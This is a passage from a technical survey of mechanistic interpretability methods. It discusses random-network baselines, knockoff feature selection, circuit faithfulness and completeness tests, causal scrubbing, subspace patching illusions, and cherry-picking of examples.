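Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead, by constraining either its feature directions or its activation patterns to random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited features to change the model's behaviour. Because editing features is a causal test, the last comparison shows that causal tests need baselines too.

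On artificial data with known features, three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

### Ranking a trained network among random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects failures like these and proposes a general test for them. It opens by replicating the fish experiment in a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions of variation in each layer, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the 5 per cent threshold because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. A simple probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance.

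The researchers separate four ways in which such results go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the data, seeds or settings, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example when she finds that a probe can read off a concept and reports that the network computes it.

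The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and random networks can expose much of the mismatch. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deeper problem.

In an appendix they set out a hypothesis test. A researcher runs her analysis on the trained network and on *N* randomised copies, scores each result the same way, and calculates

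p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If a trained network is compared with 19 random ones and none matches it, p = (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. If one does, p = 0.10, and if three do, p = 0.20. One is added to both counts because the trained network is treated as a member of the group. If it were no different from the others, it would rank first among the twenty about one time in twenty. Without the added ones, p could be 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

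The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin on sentiment in film reviews. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with simple guessing suggested.

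The last task revisited work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on whether language models represent the locations of places. The researchers kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised everything above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end, while the trained layers did better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above its random copies. The gain was modest, but it amounted to so many standard deviations because the random copies differ very little from one another. A p-value from this test therefore can't replace a report of how large the difference is.

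The number of random networks also limits how many things a researcher can test. If she tests twelve layers with the Bonferroni correction, each needs p ≤ 0.05/12, so she needs at least 239 random networks before any layer can pass. For all 600 features in the earlier example, she would need 11,999. She can use fewer by comparing the best score from the trained network with the best score from each random network. Then 19 are enough for one overall test, because every network's best score is picked from the same number of scores.

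### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation is usually an easy comparison to beat because it destroys everything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar and recommends a range of nulls that keep more of the network intact, which researchers can use to answer different questions.

| What she changes | What stays the same | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
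| All weights, including embeddings | The architecture and the text | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | Also the learned word vectors | Whether the layers add anything to those vectors |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| The checkpoint, using one from partway through training | Whatever the network had learned by then | When the result appears, and whether the behaviour it should explain appears with it |
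| The activations at one layer, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between them | Whether the result depends on particular neurons |
| The labels, by shuffling them | The whole network | Whether the probe could score this well by chance |

Some of these comparisons are useless for certain claims. A linear probe trained on rotated activations does as well as before, because its weights can rotate to match, so rotation doesn't test a probing result. It is a sensible test of a claim that a particular neuron represents something. Reinitialising a block, like ablation, may make a result disappear only because the damage was too general.

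These comparisons don't require retraining a language model. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one run of the network, and 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. The comparisons take so little compute that researchers doing exploratory work could run one before deciding which hypothesis to pursue, even though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its framework.

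### Knockoffs for choosing among features

A researcher with thousands of SAE features must also decide which to keep. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method for searching many variables while controlling the false discovery rate.

For each feature, the researcher generates a fake version called a knockoff. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but she generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't add any information about them. She then fits one classifier to the real and fake features together, and compares the weight β that the classifier gives feature *j* with the weight β̃ that it gives the knockoff:

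W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. So the number of strongly negative values is an estimate of how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The researcher accepts every feature with W of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

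and *q* is the false discovery rate she is willing to accept.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many for the method, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. With *q* set at 0.1, the method accepted 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. This means at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

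The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the real features well. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor match for SAE features because most of them are exactly zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar acknowledges this in the abstract but elsewhere claims to make no assumption of normality. The statement that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false is also too strong, because the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions and the proportion of false features in any one selection can be higher.

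Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carry no relevant signal does not follow either. The method limits false acceptances but not missed features, and when several features carry the same information, the classifier may give most of the weight to one of them. Enkhbayar also reads the most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, although useless features should produce some negative scores by chance under this method.

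The accepted features are statistically associated with the sentiment labels, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't necessarily mean the network uses them. It also doesn't necessarily mean the network learned them in training, because a feature that responds to "wonderful" predicts a positive review even in a network with random weights.

### Real structure in a random network

A feature that an SAE finds in a random network is still a real property of that network's activations. Heap and colleagues therefore raise an objection to their own result, that a similar score from a random network doesn't make a finding false. A random transformer does a simple kind of computation, and perhaps the SAE describes it correctly.

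Heap and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, *x = Dz*, with most of the amounts in *z* equal to zero. If a layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is *Wx = (WD)z*. The directions change but the amounts in *z* don't, so an SAE can still search for the same sparse features. In small simulations, random layers with a nonlinearity seemed to make activations even sparser. The paper leaves open how much either effect explains the results on real transformers. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar point about image networks, whose architecture alone can provide useful information about a picture.

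The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the claim. If a researcher says only that a layer contains information about parts of speech, a random network that matches its result does not refute her. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about the layers that failed its part-of-speech test, since much of the information came from the word embeddings and survived the random layers. But if she says that the network learned to work out parts of speech, the match removes her evidence, and she has to report how much better the trained network does than the random one.

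A matching average is also weak evidence that individual features match, as Heap and colleagues found when they looked at how widely features spread over tokens. The comparison is more informative if the researcher chooses a property that can't be read off individual words. Sentiment is a poor choice because words like "wonderful" and "terrible" reveal it. Sarcasm would be harder for a random network to pass along, and a probe that found it only in the trained network would be better evidence that training had produced the representation.

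## How much causal testing does a claimed mechanism need?

Even if a probe finds sarcasm only in the trained network, the network may not use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how much room a network has for information that it never uses. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers at every position and compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and a probe on the hidden numbers may rely on any of them.

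Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on a model's predictions in tasks involving the concept.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard example of causal testing on a whole circuit is a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small should continue prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output by patching, and proposed that the model finds the names, discounts the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Their circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" is repeated, S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to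 the end of the sentence.

The team scored the model by its logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name appears twice. The team left all the MLPs in place, so its claim about the circuit covers only attention heads.

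Wang and colleagues then set out three criteria. Write F(M) for the average score of the whole model and F(C) for that of the circuit. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but a researcher who reports only C₁ has missed C₂. So Wang and colleagues also asked for completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the researcher damages both in the same way. For every set of heads *K* inside the circuit,

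|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If *K* is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has C₂, and the gap is large.

Nobody can test every set, because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. The team tried random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small gaps. It then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

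Minimality requires that, for each head *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* and *K* together gives a noticeably different score from removing *K* alone. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1 per cent of the original score. The team could choose a different *K* for each head, so the test shows only that each head matters under some conditions, which is a fairly weak requirement.

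The team showed why several criteria are useful by testing a simpler circuit that omitted some heads, including the backup heads it had found. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Random removals showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

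Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, as a control, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Readers could judge how far to trust the circuit because Wang and colleagues acknowledged that somebody could have thought of these examples without it, that they had skipped some checks on individual heads for lack of time, and that the circuit failed their hardest test.

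### When an ablation changes nothing

In the same study, ablating all the name mover heads at once lowered the score by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over, some of which had done little copying before. Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers and guessed that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. A researcher who had seen only the small drop might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

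Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, as when either of two heads can give a model the right answer. Removing either head alone leaves the answer intact, so single ablations suggest that neither matters. Patching either head's output from a clean run into a corrupted one would restore the answer and reveal both. If the model needs both heads, single ablations reveal each of them, but patching in one alone does not restore the answer. A researcher therefore learns more by running both tests and by removing components in groups.

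An ablation can also leave a score unchanged because the model was already failing the task and its accuracy couldn't fall any further. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines experiments that set one head in GPT-2 small to zero. The paper recommends a continuous measure with room to rise or fall, a check that the code removes what the researcher thinks it removes, and comparisons with matched heads on data not used to choose the ablated head. These precautions apply to positive results as well as null ones.

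### Causal scrubbing

Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages tests whether the circuit contains the right components, but not whether each component does what the researchers claim. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing both. It treats a hypothesis as a list of the activations that a researcher could swap without changing the behaviour.

The invented researcher's corrected claim is that her head tracks the first noun. Suppose she adds that it passes on only whether that noun is singular or plural. Then the head's output on "The keys by the cabinet" should be interchangeable with its output on "The dogs near the river". Causal scrubbing makes that swap, choosing at random among inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any input. The procedure works backwards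 through the network and applies the same rule at every connection, inside the circuit as well as outside, so one run can combine activations from many sentences.

The researcher then compares the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, before and after the swaps. Researchers often report the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 when the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs, and is 3.0 after scrubbing, the scrubbed network recovers (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 75 per cent. The missing quarter means the hypothesis leaves out information the network uses.

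*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies circuits in networks whose weights are mostly zero, which should make them unusually easy to understand. Even these circuits were not fully faithful by the demanding standard of causal scrubbing, and the researchers instead replaced activations outside each circuit with their averages. They acknowledged the usual objection that averages can push a network into states it never normally reaches, but argued that such states should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also checked that removing the circuit itself destroyed the behaviour. Their defence is reasonable when the replacement values are fixed in advance, but much weaker when a researcher searches for whichever intervention has the largest effect.

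Causal scrubbing can also give a full score to a hypothesis that explains nothing. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters everywhere, the only swaps allowed are between identical activations, so it recovers all of the loss. A specific hypothesis that scores 75 per cent may therefore be more informative than a vague one that scores 95 per cent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal ways to test an explanation.

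### Statistical tests for circuits

None of these criteria includes a threshold. Wang and colleagues had no rule for deciding whether 87 per cent was good enough, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that such scores depend on the experimental settings. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits.

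Three of their tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit. They allowed this probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the score of the full model.
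- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from those.

Two of the six circuits came from small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built to run known programs, so researchers knew the correct circuits. Other researchers had found the remaining four by hand. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

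| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit fails the equivalence test if it does slightly worse than the model on every input, but passes if it does much better on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half. A pass means only that the researchers found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

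Shi and colleagues therefore added tests that are easier to pass, which compare a circuit with random circuits. In one, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random ones, which means beating at least 96 out of 100 at a 5 per cent significance level. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the whole model, and the other two passed against random circuits at 30 per cent. So the published circuits were far from arbitrary, though some were bigger than they needed to be. Removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

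The damage caused by removing a circuit was a poor measure by itself. When Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the measure was sensitive to artefacts of the data.

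### The subspace patching illusion

Since features are usually directions in activation space, researchers often want to patch a single direction and leave the rest of a component alone. If **v** is a direction of length one, they measure how far each run's activation extends along **v** and change the activation in the target run by the difference:

patched = target + (source·**v** − target·**v**) **v**.

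Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change its output through a pathway that the model does not use. This can happen in a network with two hidden numbers, (c, d). The number *c* is 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it does not affect the output. The output is 2*d*, and *d* is always 0, so the output is always 0.

A patch along **v** = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (−1, 0), replaces the target's component along **v**, −1/√2, with the source's, 1/√2. This adds √2**v** = (1, 1) to the target, giving (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 2. The network never uses *c*, but a researcher could easily conclude from this result that it stores the concept along **v** and uses it to set the output.

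The direction **v** is the sum of two others, *c* and *d*. Makelov and colleagues call *c* causally disconnected because it differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, and *d* dormant because it could affect the output but doesn't vary on real inputs. Patching along either one alone changes nothing, but patching along **v** changes the output because it uses the variation in *c* to move the activation along *d*.

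They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They ran the search on the MLP in layer 8, which the original study had found to make no significant contribution, and on the residual stream just after layer 8, which the information about position has to pass through. The table gives the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

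| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |
| The whole component | −8 | 123.6 |

Removing the part that later layers can't read took away most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, though its disconnected part had to be approximated by the directions that the three name mover heads do not read when deciding where to attend. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, its activations contained a direction with an even stronger effect.

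The finding may also explain why a well-known method for overwriting a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. This had puzzled earlier researchers. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction, so it may work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regarded the results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason this variation should avoid the directions that the next layer ignores. A good direction may therefore have a component that has no effect on the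 next layer.

They supported this with a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second number plus the third, so it returns x. The third number carries the signal, and patching along it should count as faithful. Wu and colleagues split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the part that affects the output. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore classify this good direction as an illusion.

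This calculation uses the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the good direction passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes it. However, the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes after rescaling, because with a single output every direction leaves the same readable part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction was artificial there, since rotating the hidden state swaps the good and misleading directions. They argued that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

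The other objections concern the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 small switch to the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, and Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. They also distrusted the percentage reduction, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 gives a reduction of about 50 per cent without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit usually contribute to one signal, so three such components together would change the answer. On facts, Wu and colleagues objected that the search was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it might have learned only to return the other answer. This objection does not apply to the indirect object experiment, where the test sentences used new names, places and templates.

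The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the position information in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, and almost none in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a direction like the one in the MLP represents. Wu and colleagues would take a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure, perhaps two copies of a signal that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

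The example with *c* and *d* shows only that a successful patch isn't enough to establish that the network uses the direction. The check that Makelov and colleagues recommend is still worth running. It works perfectly in that example, because only the *d* direction remains after the researcher removes the disconnected part, and patching along *d* does nothing.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

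Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one value for it. A researcher might hope that enough causal tests would likewise rule out every explanation but one.

The networks were small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to work out "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", and require both. Another is to work out "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and accept either. Both methods always give the same result, but the second has the same intermediate values for two 0s as for two 1s, while the first has different ones.

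The researchers tested the two main strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. Using this strategy, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for the places in the network that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, a researcher sets one of those values to what it would be on another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of matching answers is called interchange intervention accuracy. Several algorithms scored a perfect 1, and a single algorithm could score 1 in several places in the network.

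These explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail but disagree about what happens inside the network. More data would not help, since every candidate already fits perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the problem in causal methods to overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. For probes and SAEs, where many models can fit the same activations, it recommends limiting which explanations a researcher may consider. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither guarantees a unique answer.

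These experiments can't show how common the problem is in large language models, because nobody can enumerate every explanation of such a model. A richer task may rule out more explanations, but a larger network has more places where one could fit.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes causal abstraction, a formal theory for finding algorithms inside networks, as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a correct abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as the matching change in the network. The researcher needs an alignment map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables to decide which changes match.

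Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. The problem is similar to the one with large probes in the previous section. If a network's activations differ between inputs, as they can even when its weights are random, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations and assign whatever value the algorithm needs, so the map does the computing instead of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this result as evidence that causal abstraction can produce explanations for random networks.

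Most researchers allow only linear maps between a network and the algorithm it is claimed to implement, on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex a map should be without it. A perfect accuracy score therefore depends partly on an assumption about how networks store information, which the score doesn't test. A sensible response is to report the kind of map along with the accuracy, and to run the same search on a random network.

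### What a passed test supports

A passed causal test supports a claim about particular inputs and a particular intervention. The invented researcher's patching score was correct for her sentences, but her description of the head was wrong. If she finds a circuit that achieves 87 per cent of the model's score, she can say that the circuit is enough for most of the behaviour when the other heads take their average values, but not that the model has no other way of producing it. If she patches a direction and the answer changes, she can say that she can control the answer through that direction, but she needs the further checks before she says that the model itself uses the direction to control its answer.

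How much causal testing a claimed mechanism needs depends on what the finding is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, on which an explanation only has to let people predict or manipulate the network, and two incompatible explanations can both do that. A researcher who wants to steer a model may be content with any direction that works reliably and has few side effects. A researcher who wants to claim that a model can no longer do something dangerous because she has removed the mechanism needs much stronger evidence, since a backup pathway would make the claim false. She needs evidence of completeness, the criterion on which the indirect object circuit did worst, and removing components at random would not have been enough to reveal that weakness.

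## How are examples chosen, and how often does the method succeed?

A causal test supports a claim about the inputs a researcher tested, so it matters how she chose them and which results she published. She may try dozens of prompts, features or layers and put the clearest few in her paper. This is cherry-picking, and it can happen without any intention to mislead, because the clearest cases are also the easiest to explain.

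### What three good examples can show

Suppose a researcher's method gives a clear explanation on 25 per cent of prompts. She tries twelve prompts, gets about three clear explanations and prints those. If the method worked on every prompt, she might still print only three of the twelve because a paper has limited room, so readers would see much the same paper in both cases.

Readers would learn more about how often a method works from three prompts picked at random than from three successes the researcher selected. A method that always works is 64 times as likely to succeed on three random prompts as a method that works on a quarter of prompts. If the researcher instead tries twelve prompts and shows three successes, the weaker method can supply them about 61 per cent of the time, and the ratio drops from 64 to about 1.6. If she keeps trying prompts until she has three successes, either method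 will eventually supply them, so the ratio is 1 and the examples give no evidence of how often the method works.

Three examples are weak evidence of a method's success rate, even if they are chosen at random and the method succeeds on all of them. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of three successes in three random draws is *p*³, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.37. Three successes therefore rule out only rates below about 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten successes out of ten would rule out rates below 74 per cent, and it would take 59 out of 59 to rule out rates below 95 per cent.

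A researcher can also choose a measure after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what would have changed a model's decision. In one invented example, a model refuses a woman a loan. It would have approved her if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man, or if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. A lender that prefers explanations with the fewest changes should give her the one that mentions gender. But the other explanation scores slightly better on a standard measure of distance, so the lender can look at both and then say that it ranks explanations by distance.

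Hinns and colleagues found that outside auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations varied so much. They recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A circuit researcher who chooses a faithfulness measure after seeing the scores has the same freedom to cherry-pick, though Hinns and colleagues did not study circuits.

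### The BERT illusion

Researchers often label a neuron or feature after reading its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and sorted the sentences by how strongly each activated particular neurons in the last layer.

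The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Among Quora questions, they asked what a song meant. In a Wikipedia-based collection, they reported events on particular dates, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. A researcher who had only the Quora questions might have reported a neuron for the meanings of songs, and none of her examples would have been evidence against it.

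To find out how common this was, the team showed sets of ten sentences to annotators, with two annotators per set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random sentences. Some of the top examples were for neurons and others for random directions in activation space. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
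|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80 | 8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 14 | 38 |

Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that a neuron is special. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The most atypical 1 per cent of the Quora questions also supplied 48 per cent of all top examples, though the illusion persisted when the team removed them. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, since one found a pattern in 56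 per cent of directions and another found 1.6 patterns per direction.

The study was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and it used one vector per sentence, whereas much current work examines individual tokens. SAE features may well hold up better than BERT's neurons. A researcher can check this with little work by trying a second collection of text and a few random directions.

### Samples from the whole range

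Ten sentences out of 164,246 Quora questions are 0.006 per cent of the data, all from one extreme. To examine the rest, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. A steady trend would appear by chance 1.7 per cent of the time, because only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall throughout.

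Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9 per cent had one in all four collections. Chance would almost never produce a steady trend in all four, so BERT does seem to have some directions that keep the same meaning across collections. However, most of the trends a researcher would see in one collection would not hold in all the others.

The same approach works for SAE features. Suppose the researcher has a feature that is active on 10,000 tokens, and she labels it "legal contracts" because the 20 strongest activations all come from contracts. She then divides the 10,000 tokens into ten equal groups by activation strength and reads ten random passages from each. All ten passages in the strongest group are from contracts, compared with four in a middle group, none in the weakest, and 40 of the 100 overall. Her label fits the feature's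 strongest activations but not most of its activations. The weak activations may be noise that later layers ignore, which she can check by setting them to zero and seeing whether the model's output changes.

Even this sample misses contracts that don't activate the feature. Lan and colleagues list absorption, where a feature fails to fire on some instances of its concept, among the pitfalls of SAEs. To measure how often this happens, she has to start from a collection of contracts and count how many activate the feature.

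The label also depends on which examples the researcher draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports one SAE feature that received five different labels from five draws of examples, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". A similarity score for the labels ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. One feature can't show how common this problem is, but readers can't detect it in a paper that prints only one label.

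### Success rates in published work

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) are open about how often their method fails. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features belong to a more interpretable replacement model, built from the cross-layer transcoders described earlier, so the team treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model.

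In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the paper's examples as success cases and a biased sample, and refer readers to Ameisen and colleagues for a more systematic evaluation. They also tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments, and they fixed their feature labels before measuring the effects of interventions. This makes it harder to pick cases or wording to suit the results.

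The estimate is still rough. "Satisfying" is a matter of judgement, and the team says the share is hard to quantify precisely. The uncertainty also depends on how many prompts were tried. With 10 successes on 40 random prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent, while 100 successes on 400 would narrow the range to 21 to 29 per cent. If researchers try prompts that they expect to be interesting, the rate on ordinary prompts could be quite different.

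A success rate can also reflect both how often a model uses a mechanism and how often the method detects it. In one case study, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a line ending in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan. Neither the figure alone nor a successful repeat of the rabbit example by another group could settle which.

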